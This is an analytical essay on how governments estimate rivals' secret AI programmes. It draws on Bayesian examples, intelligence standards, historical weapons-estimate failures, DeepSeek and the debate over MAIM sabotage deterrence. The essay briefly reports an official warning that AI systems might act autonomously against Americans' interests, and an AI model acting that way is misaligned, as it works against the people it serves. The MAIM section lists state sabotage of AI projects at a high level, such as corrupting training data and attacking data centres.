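| Dozens of leading model researchers disappear from public work | Surprising | Expected |

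More reports of the recordings and the servers don't help to choose between the two explanations. Evidence that chips and researchers had gone missing would help a great deal. The lack of such evidence also matters, provided that someone has looked for it.

Analysts also have to state the assumptions their conclusion depends on. One here is that a general model still needs tens of thousands of chips. If a new method cut that number to a few hundred, a general model would leave as few traces as an adapted one, and the last two rows of the table would no longer help.

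### What an alarm or a silence is worth

A short calculation shows how far a warning, or the lack of one, should change an analyst's mind. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a secret programme. The intelligence services have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real programme, and a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm when there isn't one. In 1,000 such cases the results would be:

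| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme exists | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No programme | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose intelligence services assess 1,000 cases, 100 of which involve a secret programme. They detect 80 of the programmes, miss 20, and raise 45 false alarms in the other 900 cases. The probability that a programme exists is then 80 ÷ 125, or 64 per cent, if they raise an alarm, and 20 ÷ 875, or about 2 per cent, if they do not. More than a third of the alarms are false, even though the services raise one in only 5 per cent of the cases without a programme, because those cases are nine times as common as cases with one.

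How much a government should be reassured by finding no signs of a secret programme depends on how likely it was to detect one. The chance of detecting a robot-control model trained in a single room might be 20 per cent instead of 80. Finding nothing would then lower the estimated probability that a programme exists only from 10 per cent to about 9, and an alarm would raise it only to 31.

The starting probability can matter even more. The original alarm raises the probability to 14 per cent for an analyst who starts at 1 per cent, and to 87 per cent for one who starts at 30 per cent. Kuiken's assumption that China's best work is "behind the curtain" amounts to a high starting probability. People who share it will find a weak report convincing and sceptics will dismiss it, though both may be reasoning correctly from their starting probabilities.

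A second alarm from an independent source would raise the probability from 64 per cent to about 97. If the second alarm came from the same informant through another agency, the probability should stay at 64 per cent. ODNI requires analysts to describe their sources, including the sources' access and possible bias, which makes it easier to spot when one informant has been counted twice.

All the figures in this example are assumptions. The real chance of detecting a secret AI programme is unknown, because nobody knows how many have gone undetected.

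### Putting a probability into words

American analysts usually express probabilities in words. Kent described a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

ODNI now gives each phrase a range. The rule is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, the formal name of its *Analytic Standards*.

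| Phrase | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the worked example, a single alarm would move the assessment of a secret programme from "very unlikely" to "likely". A minister who heard only "likely" might not realise that the analysts still saw a 36 per cent chance that no programme existed. The terms also cover wide ranges. "Unlikely" can mean a 45 per cent chance, which is far too high for a government to ignore if the programme could threaten its nuclear forces.

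Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, which is separate from the likelihood they assign. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and on how well the analysts understand the subject. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give a secret robot programme an even chance of existing, but with low confidence, because the next report could change the figure completely. ODNI doesn't allow a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

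A critic in The Cipher Brief calls ODNI's probability scale restrictive and cumbersome, and argues that the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call. The critic says analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the scale, which the critic defines as less than 30 per cent of the time. "Quite unlikely" isn't on the scale, and 30 per cent falls in the middle of the range ODNI calls "unlikely", so the example is a fairly good argument for fixed meanings.

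### The American view in public

The published American assessment of Chinese AI contains almost none of this detail. In its *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and said that it aims to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030, a date China made public in its 2017 AI plan. The assessment attributes China's rapid adoption of AI to its large talent pool, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

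The section on AI gives no estimate of how far behind China is or how likely it is to catch up. It mentions the growing autonomy of uncrewed vehicles but not humanoids, human-level AI or a secret programme. The agencies were more specific on other subjects, judging that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and projecting that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

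Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, gave senators much the same account of AI on 18 March. She also warned that machines might act autonomously against Americans' interests, but gave no figures for China's progress (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

In a passage on weapons of mass destruction, the agencies acknowledge that dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, make it harder for them to detect new weapons and follow their development. General robots would be an extreme case, because the same machine could stack boxes in a supermarket or artillery shells in a military depot.

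If a public report doesn't mention a secret programme, that is very weak evidence that none exists. Agencies that knew of one would probably leave it out to avoid revealing their sources.

### How China and Britain judge foreign AI

Much less is public about how China's government assesses American AI. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for software that would forecast technological developments and world events from news, social media and business data. Some specified "deep web crawling and big data mining". The requests don't show whether the software worked or whether Chinese leaders trusted it.

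Such a system would have plenty of text to process about American AI, including the congressional commission's call for a national AGI project and the public debate that followed. If it counted mentions, it could easily flag that debate as evidence of a hidden project.

Britain's AI Security Institute works much like CAISI. Joint tests, such as the one of Kimi K3, involve more testers and more kinds of test, but they don't give either government access to models that China has not released.

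### Proposals for better warning

In August 2026 IFP proposed that the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the FBI bring US spying on Chinese technology into a joint team with one leadership and shared computer systems. The NSA intercepts communications, the CIA runs agents abroad and the FBI hunts foreign spies at home. The team would target Chinese regulators, the executives and lead researchers of AI laboratories, the laboratories' networks, and the companies that supply the laboratories with chips and computer services.

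IFP also wants analysts of Chinese technology in every relevant agency to see all the raw reports on the subject from spies and intercepts. The analysts would use these reports to warn of imminent dangers from Chinese AI, leaks in chip export controls and broken safety commitments. An analyst who understands how engineers train models might recognise the importance of a sentence that a general reader would leave out of a summary. To add this expertise, IFP suggests hiring AI specialists from private companies under contract.

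Wider access would carry the same risk as the open meetings at Los Alamos, because one spy who could read every raw report could expose many sources. The agencies might limit the damage by hiding informants' identities, but analysts need to know something about a source to judge its credibility.

IFP also proposes tracking large foreign stocks of chips, and how their owners use them, as agencies already track the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The agencies would combine spying and satellite images with records of chip sales. The comparison with bomb material is only partly convincing, because a large stock of highly enriched uranium is suspicious in itself, whereas ordinary companies own tens of thousands of AI chips. Tracking would be much better at finding an undeclared data centre than at revealing a military project that rents space in a known one.

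Hastings-Woodhouse proposes putting some of the analysts inside an American AGI project, if the government ever creates one. Her geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and prepare plans for events such as a rival reaching AGI or stealing the project's weights. Its staff could learn from the project's engineers what a real breakthrough looks like. But they would also work for an organisation that could expect more money if its rivals seemed close behind. ODNI's standards say that a preference for a particular policy must not influence an assessment. This would be easier to ensure if a separate team checked the division's conclusions.

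## How accurate have such assessments been?

Governments have both underestimated and overestimated hidden programmes. Western governments failed to recognise the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme for more than a decade, and the United States went to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. American and British estimates of nuclear programmes have been right more often than these failures suggest, and their errors were usually underestimates. Governments' mistakes about foreign computers and AI have mostly come from misreading public information.

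### The German and Soviet bombs

From 1939, scientists in Britain and the United States feared, with good reason, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. After invading Norway, it ordered more heavy water (a rare form of water useful in some reactors) from a plant there.

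These signs fitted a bomb project, but they also fitted the small reactor research project that Germany actually had. In 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they never assigned more than about a hundred scientists to the work. British intelligence had largely worked this out by early 1944. The Americans remained worried until that November, when an Army mission called Alsos found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The Allies had judged correctly what German scientists might be able to do, but wrongly assumed that the German government had decided to fund a bomb project.

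The Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. By July 1948 the CIA was giving mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. It last repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

The analysts had very little evidence. The declassified *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* says it was impossible to determine how far the project had got. Its few pieces of inside information included a report that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947. That may well have been true, but it was out of date. Other reports came from people who had returned from the Soviet Union. One, quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, described a rumoured atomic plant at Chirchik with six large brick buildings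 behind an electrified fence thirty feet high. The report showed that the site was important but did not establish what it made.

Better evidence also led to a wrong date. A joint committee of American agencies had proof that the Soviet Union was starting to produce heavy water on a large scale. The committee reasoned that if the Soviets made plutonium only in heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough for a bomb before mid-1951, according to a document published by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified records. The analysts stated this assumption openly, but it was false. The first Soviet production reactor used graphite instead of heavy water.

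Analysts estimating when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb warned that long-range estimates were "at best educated guesswork", but the first Soviet test came about ten months before the earliest date they considered remotely possible. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that an error of a "few months" did not amount to surprise. That is fair only if one ignores the "most probable" date, which was nearly four years too late.

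American intelligence had misjudged the project for years, but it found evidence of the test within a week because a nuclear explosion scatters material that nothing else produces. On 3 September an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris, according to the National Security Archive. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. History News Network reports that this shocked the Soviets, who did not know the United States could identify a distant nuclear blast.

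### A missed programme and a false alarm

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

Western agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but did not know how large the programme was. They had a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1994 an international research team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

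Western intelligence agencies learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. By then Biopreparat was about 16 years old. Its cover worked because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Western analysts also tended to doubt that biological weapons were worth the effort, partly because the United States had given up its own in 1969.

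Analysts can overcorrect after underestimating a weapons programme, as they did with Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was much more advanced than Western agencies had believed. Many analysts concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding such work and would keep doing so.

In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of the agencies involved thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the evidence was Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes were more likely to be for rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories depended heavily on one Iraqi informant in Germany, known as Curveball, who had made the story up.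 American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him, but the CIA could not question him until 2004.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons. They had treated ambiguous purchases as confirmation that Iraq had weapons programmes, and the lack of better evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them successfully. Saddam Hussein had also left it unclear whether he had such weapons, partly to deter Iran.

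On this reasoning no discovery could have changed the analysts' minds, which is also the weakness of Webster's argument about the Beijing military complex.

### Soviet cybernetics and Japan's Fifth Generation

Two false alarms about foreign computing began with publicly announced government plans. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party promised in its new programme to use cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to run the economy. The CIA assigned a small group under the analyst John Ford to study the subject. The group's warnings reached the White House, and in October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, wrote that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage". He feared that self-teaching computers might be managing whole Soviet industries by 1970.

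Viktor Glushkov, a leading Soviet computer scientist, proposed a national network of thousands of computer centres for planning the economy. But ministries did not want to share control of their data, and in 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to fund the full network. The country instead built many separate systems that could not easily exchange information, and its industry increasingly copied IBM's computers. American analysts had understood the Soviet ambition better than the political and engineering obstacles to it.

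The second alarm was about Japan, an ally. In 1982 its trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason, learn and hold conversations. The scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a popular 1983 book that Japan might take over the computer industry. That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade. Its goals included a self-driving military vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

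The Japanese project built working parallel computers but nothing close to a conversational machine, and ended in 1992 with little commercial success. Its engineers had bet on specialised hardware and on programming with rules of logic, while ordinary computers improved quickly and became good enough for most customers. Foreign observers had treated the project's goals as a forecast. Better spying would have helped little, since the Japanese researchers themselves did not know whether the approach would work.

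China's 2017 AI plan poses the same problem, since the Soviet and Japanese plans were just as sincere.

### What outsiders could have known about DeepSeek

Many people in Washington took too little notice of DeepSeek's programme, though it was largely public. The Chinese company released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an article for Stanford University, and The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* list much of the information available before the reaction peaked.

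| Date | Public information about DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese media describe the company's aim of building AGI and its large new office |
| Mid-2024 | Its V2 model sets off a price war among Chinese AI companies |
| July 2024 | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explains his strategy in a long interview |
| December 2024 | A technical report gives V3's design, number of chips and training cost |

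American companies that follow the industry, such as SemiAnalysis, had also written about DeepSeek. Yet senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many leading AI developers, said its success had surprised them. On 27 January 2025, about a month after the V3 report came out, Nvidia's shares fell 18 per cent, cutting its market value by $589 billion. The shares rose about 9 per cent the next day.

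Officials' statements are weak evidence of what the intelligence agencies knew. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot in the autumn of 2024, and The Cipher Brief acknowledges that much of the agencies' work is classified. An analyst may have written an accurate warning that no senior official read. That would still be a failure, but better analysis of DeepSeek's progress would not have prevented it.

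The low training cost caused much of the shock. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this comes to

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

This figure covers the successful training of V3, but not the earlier research, the failed experiments or the purchase of the chips. Unnamed experts told Reuters that the company might have spent more than $1 billion on chips for earlier stages. In *Written Testimony*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, asked whether DeepSeek had told the truth about using only H800s. *Congressional Testimony* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that a House committee thought it "highly likely" that the company had built R1 partly by distilling OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek benefited from research that OpenAI had paid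 for.

In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, told a House subcommittee that the surprise over DeepSeek had exposed a lack of technical expertise in the government. He compared it to Huawei's 2023 release of a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, which few in Washington had expected. In his view, the government initially relied on DeepSeek's account of its own models because no official team had an independent one. He proposed a team that would use published research, code and earlier weights to predict what unreleased foreign models could do. The team would combine intelligence reports with advice from American developers, and would need people who had trained leading models.

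Fist also argued that the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, was misleading. Sputnik was a dramatic leap, while V3 was roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that some observers thought the reaction excessive and distrusted DeepSeek's claims (Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*).

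Later evidence supports the more cautious view of DeepSeek's position. In April 2026 CAISI still put the company about eight months behind the leading American models, so it had neither overtaken them nor fallen further behind. But V3 was a real achievement, with chip costs that Fist estimates at about a tenth of those of similar American models from eight months earlier. A competent team could have reached both conclusions in the month between the technical report and the market fall. The case is therefore a strong argument for better analysis rather than more spying.

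### How often nuclear estimates were right

Famous failures are a biased sample, because investigators rarely examine estimates that turned out to be correct. Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority in 2018, compared American, British, and West and East German estimates of nuclear programmes during the Cold War with what later became known. American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while the German estimates were wrong half the time.

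A score above 90 per cent may be less impressive than it sounds. If 5 countries in 100 were trying to build a bomb, an analyst who always answered "no" would be right 95 per cent of the time but would miss every programme. The poor results of the continental agencies suggest that some of the questions were harder than that, if the agencies were judging similar countries.

Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. The 2002 overestimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was therefore a rare kind of error, although its consequences made it the best known. Agencies have been better at general warnings than at exact dates. American analysts predicted decades in advance roughly when North Korea would be able to threaten the US mainland, but they failed to predict particular nuclear and missile tests.

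Bollfrass found that agencies judged larger and more complex programmes less accurately, even though such programmes offer more to observe. They also did worse with countries that imported much of their equipment, such as Pakistan. British and American intelligence watched its chief buyer, A.Q. Khan, for years and still underestimated how far the programme had advanced. Analysts may have known about most of the purchases without knowing how well the engineers were using them.

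### The programmes nobody found

Even a good record of assessments is little guide to how long a programme can stay hidden, but five well-known nuclear cases give a rough idea. The Israeli dates come from the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, and the others are approximate. In some cases an agency may have known earlier than it admitted.

| Programme | Work began | Outsiders recognised it | Delay |
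|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's magnetic enrichment of uranium | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years |
| Israel's enlarged nuclear programme | 1956–57 | 1961 | 4 to 5 years |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2000 | 2002 | 2 years |
| North Korea's new enrichment plant | 2009 | 2010 | 1 to 2 years |

The middle value is between four and five years. American detection played little part in two of the discoveries. Israel told the United States about the Syrian reactor, and North Korea showed its enrichment plant to a visiting Stanford professor. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations* quotes the former CIA officer Bruce Riedel as saying, "We found these at the last moment, if we found them at all." In the study, a Pentagon advisory board expected satellite photographs to be of limited use in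 future and recommended borrowing cyber and data-analysis methods from the NSA.

The table can include only programmes that somebody eventually discovered. This selection problem makes the average delay look too short. Suppose 100 secret programmes start on the same day, and outsiders have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding any that are still hidden. The true average delay is five years. After five years, outsiders will have found

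100 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 67 programmes

The 67 known programmes were discovered after about 2.6 years on average. An analyst who studied only these would think that discovery took about half as long as it really does, and would not know that 33 programmes were still running. The error would be worse if the hidden programmes were also the best run, which seems likely.

Judgments about inspections have the same problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) older inspection system missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The stricter rules that began in the late 1990s have no known major failures, but this is weak evidence that they work, because almost no state under them is known to have tried to build a bomb. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the contest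 between hiding and finding. It assumes one covert attempt every 20 years on average and notes that this fits the IAEA's estimate of a roughly 90 per cent chance of detection, but nobody can check either number against attempts that remain secret.

For nuclear weapons the missing cases are probably few. A country with a bomb usually tests it, announces it or wants its enemies to suspect it, and there have been decades for defectors to talk and governments to fall. According to the summary of the 2023 paper, in every programme that the IAEA's older system missed, somebody discovered the work or the state gave up before it had a weapon. But South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before telling the world in 1993. Outsiders had long suspected the programme, but they learned how many weapons it had made only from the government.

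Any secret AI programme has had much less time to come to light than the nuclear ones had. The delays in discovering nuclear programmes suggest that a covert AI programme begun by a state in 2024 might easily still be hidden in October 2026. This is not evidence that such a programme exists, but a few years without a discovery offer little reassurance that none does.

### What carries over to AI

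Small nuclear and AI projects are both hard to find. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* explains that a covert enrichment plant is more likely to escape detection if it is small and runs for a shorter time, but a very small plant takes longer to make enough uranium for a bomb. A robot-control model has no equivalent minimum quantity, because one trained copy is enough. Bollfrass found that agencies judge large programmes less accurately, but that doesn't mean they would detect small ones. He studied how well analysts understood programmes, and a small AI project might never come to their attention.

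Civilian use of a technology can make a secret weapons programme easier or harder to detect. Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be discovered. Bollfrass found that agencies more often misjudged programmes that produced nuclear energy, but that stricter IAEA inspections improved their estimates. Both findings can hold if a civilian programme confuses analysts but also attracts inspectors. Civilian AI work also confuses analysts, but no international body visits the thousands of companies that train models and buy robots to check their accounts. Biopreparat is therefore a closer comparison than a nuclear power station, because nobody routinely inspected Soviet vaccine factories either.

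Late discovery is less useful for AI because the technology advances so quickly. The typical delay in nuclear cases, four to five years, is longer than the period from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to October 2026. Estimates also go out of date sooner. In 1949 the CIA could repeat a year-old forecast without seeming careless, but within a year a new AI model can overtake every model in the previous assessment. Even an accurate estimate of a rival's software might be badly wrong by then.

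Software also leaves much less physical evidence than nuclear work does. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, and enrichment raises that share. Inspectors can therefore test dust, soil or water for uranium particles with unnatural proportions. In Iran they found processed uranium at three undeclared sites, which the government struggled to explain. Even so, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a review of detection methods, reports that nobody had deployed a robust system for finding secret programmes from a distance, partly because sensors were expensive and countermeasures simple. AI is harder still to detect this way, because neither building nor deleting a model leaves such particles behind.

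The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) tried to estimate the largest undeclared stockpile or production activity that might escape detection, instead of asking only whether one existed. The same approach suits AI better than searching for a single secret laboratory. An agency might be confident that a rival has no hidden site with 145,000 chips but recognise that it would probably miss one with 290.

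For the smaller site, an agency would depend mostly on human sources, as Britain did when Pasechnik defected. Western governments still needed visits and further defectors to confirm his account of Biopreparat's work. An engineer who left a secret robot project might bring the model weights on a memory stick, and the receiving government could check the engineer's account by running them in a robot.

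## What happens when rivals misjudge each other?

A government that misjudges a rival's AI programme may attack a country that has no secret programme, or fail to respond while a real one overtakes its own. Leaders who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage will fear missing a real programme far more than acting on a false alarm, and may accept weak evidence as grounds for sabotage or even war. A state that wrongly thinks it is losing may also skip safety work to catch up.

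### How much evidence is enough to act?

A simple rule compares the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a rival has a hidden programme, C_f the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_m the cost of missing a real programme. Assume that action always stops a real programme and costs nothing when it does. A state that acts then expects to lose (1 − p) × C_f, and a state that waits expects to lose p × C_m. Acting has the lower expected loss when

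p > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

If missing a programme is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold for acting | Mistaken attacks per 100 made at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50 |
| 4 times | 20% | 80 |
| 9 times | 10% | 90 |
| 99 times | 1% | 99 |

Leaders who believe that a lead in the race would be decisive move towards the bottom of the table. If they think that losing means permanent subjugation, an attack can look rational to them even when it will almost certainly hit a country with no programme. Good intelligence may not stop them, because even a competent search that finds nothing can leave too much doubt. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, such a search still left a probability of about 2 per cent that a programme existed, which is above an attack threshold of 1 per cent.

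The arithmetic is sound, but the values of C_m and C_f are guesses. C_m depends on a forecast about technology that nobody has built, so an adviser who exaggerates the danger can lower the threshold without producing any evidence. C_f may include nuclear retaliation, which could make it as large as C_m and raise the threshold back to 50 per cent. C_f also depends on the response. A 1 per cent suspicion is a terrible reason to fire a missile, but it easily justifies buying more satellite photographs, because a false alarm would then do very little harm.

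Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what might tempt states to go to war over AGI. The newsletter Import AI concludes from it that the danger of an attack depends heavily on whether leaders believe in very powerful AI. Government advisers therefore face an awkward choice, because explaining what AI might do could also give leaders a reason to attack.

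### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the temptation to attack early into a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state deters the others by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for AI dominance. States would have reason to stop such a project because a rival that controlled superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone.

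Governments have considered such attacks before. The United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Under MAIM, sabotage would start quietly and become more violent only if quieter steps failed.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's messages, breaking into employees' phones |
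| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down cooling or a power station, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They still want governments to make the standoff safer by explaining in advance what each step of escalation means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody destroys a site that only runs consumer AI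 services.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, while MAIM depends on attacking before the rival finishes its project. A state therefore has to know what its rival is doing and how far along it is.

Covert sabotage could also cause false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which would help saboteurs hide. A developer whose run failed for an ordinary reason might therefore suspect a foreign attack and ask its government to retaliate.

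### Could rivals see enough?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he makes four objections:

1. Chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, because a better algorithm or more efficient use of data can matter as much. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service.
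2. A breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond.
3. Spies would have to watch many laboratories, some of them spread over several sites. At least a dozen in the United States alone are developing leading models.
4. Watching is itself provocative. A spy with enough access to judge a model can usually steal its secrets too, and the victim cannot tell which the spy came for.

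The third objection is weaker for the largest training runs, which still need big data centres, than for new ideas or a robot-control model trained in one room. The fourth is hard to answer because MAIM depends on the spying that would cause the trouble. Arnold also describes how each side's fear could increase the other's. Each government might expect to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so decide to attack first.

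The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a related problem with MAIM's red line, the action that would trigger sabotage. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line: a rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, outsiders must be able to monitor it, and everyone must know where it is. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help as one such line. But AI that writes ordinary software is already close to AI that does research, and companies can hand over the work gradually, so a rival might never see a day when the line was clearly crossed.

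Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead use a threat unrelated to AI to make its rival open its laboratories, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

Two further conditions are that the attacker can carry out its threat and is willing to do so. Developers monitor training closely and can restart from a saved copy if someone corrupts a run. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that the MIRI author has seen, the American and Chinese players routinely slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them. A handful of games is weak evidence, though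 the results are consistent with the Stuxnet case.

The last two conditions are that the threatened harm outweighs the prize and that the rival's leaders respond to such threats at all. If they think the prize is permanent security, the threat of a delay may not deter them. The attacker would then have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to start a war. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these activities far more easily, but restricting them would also delay the benefits of AI. MIRI has long wanted to halt the most advanced AI, but its criticism of the red line doesn't depend on that view.

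In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the case that he and two fellow RAND researchers made against MAIM. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence on the other side's progress would not be reliable enough to justify a war. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both governments study each other with near paranoia.

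Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give one country control of the rest. If that is right, missing one step matters much less, and a country should need a stronger reason to attack. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, improve their intelligence gathering, keep up with each other's progress and make their societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend making the AI industry more resilient. However, Mazarr's protective measures include hiding and dispersing AI equipment, which would leave a rival able to see less and might make it more suspicious.

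### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI and prepare cyberattacks in case they need them, a known sequence of warnings would be safer than improvised ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the danger would not exist without the MAIM proposal, but a weaker one to RAND, because an official policy of sabotage could make attacks more acceptable and so more frequent.

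Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat to enforce a red line can work without being precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, but they have never said exactly how destructive, and no enemy has tested the threat by blacking out the American power grid. A bigger problem for red lines on AI is that rivals may not know whether one has been crossed. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but a company could put thousands of AI researchers to work without anyone outside the building knowing.

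They also dispute how fast this would happen. They say most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. If the process took only weeks, they would fall back on inspections and an earlier red line.

The RAND team had also argued that a state has little reason to give in, since stopping its own project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to talk or allow inspections would reveal its intentions. That last inference is risky, because a state that feared sabotage would protect its data centres whether or not it wanted to dominate anyone.

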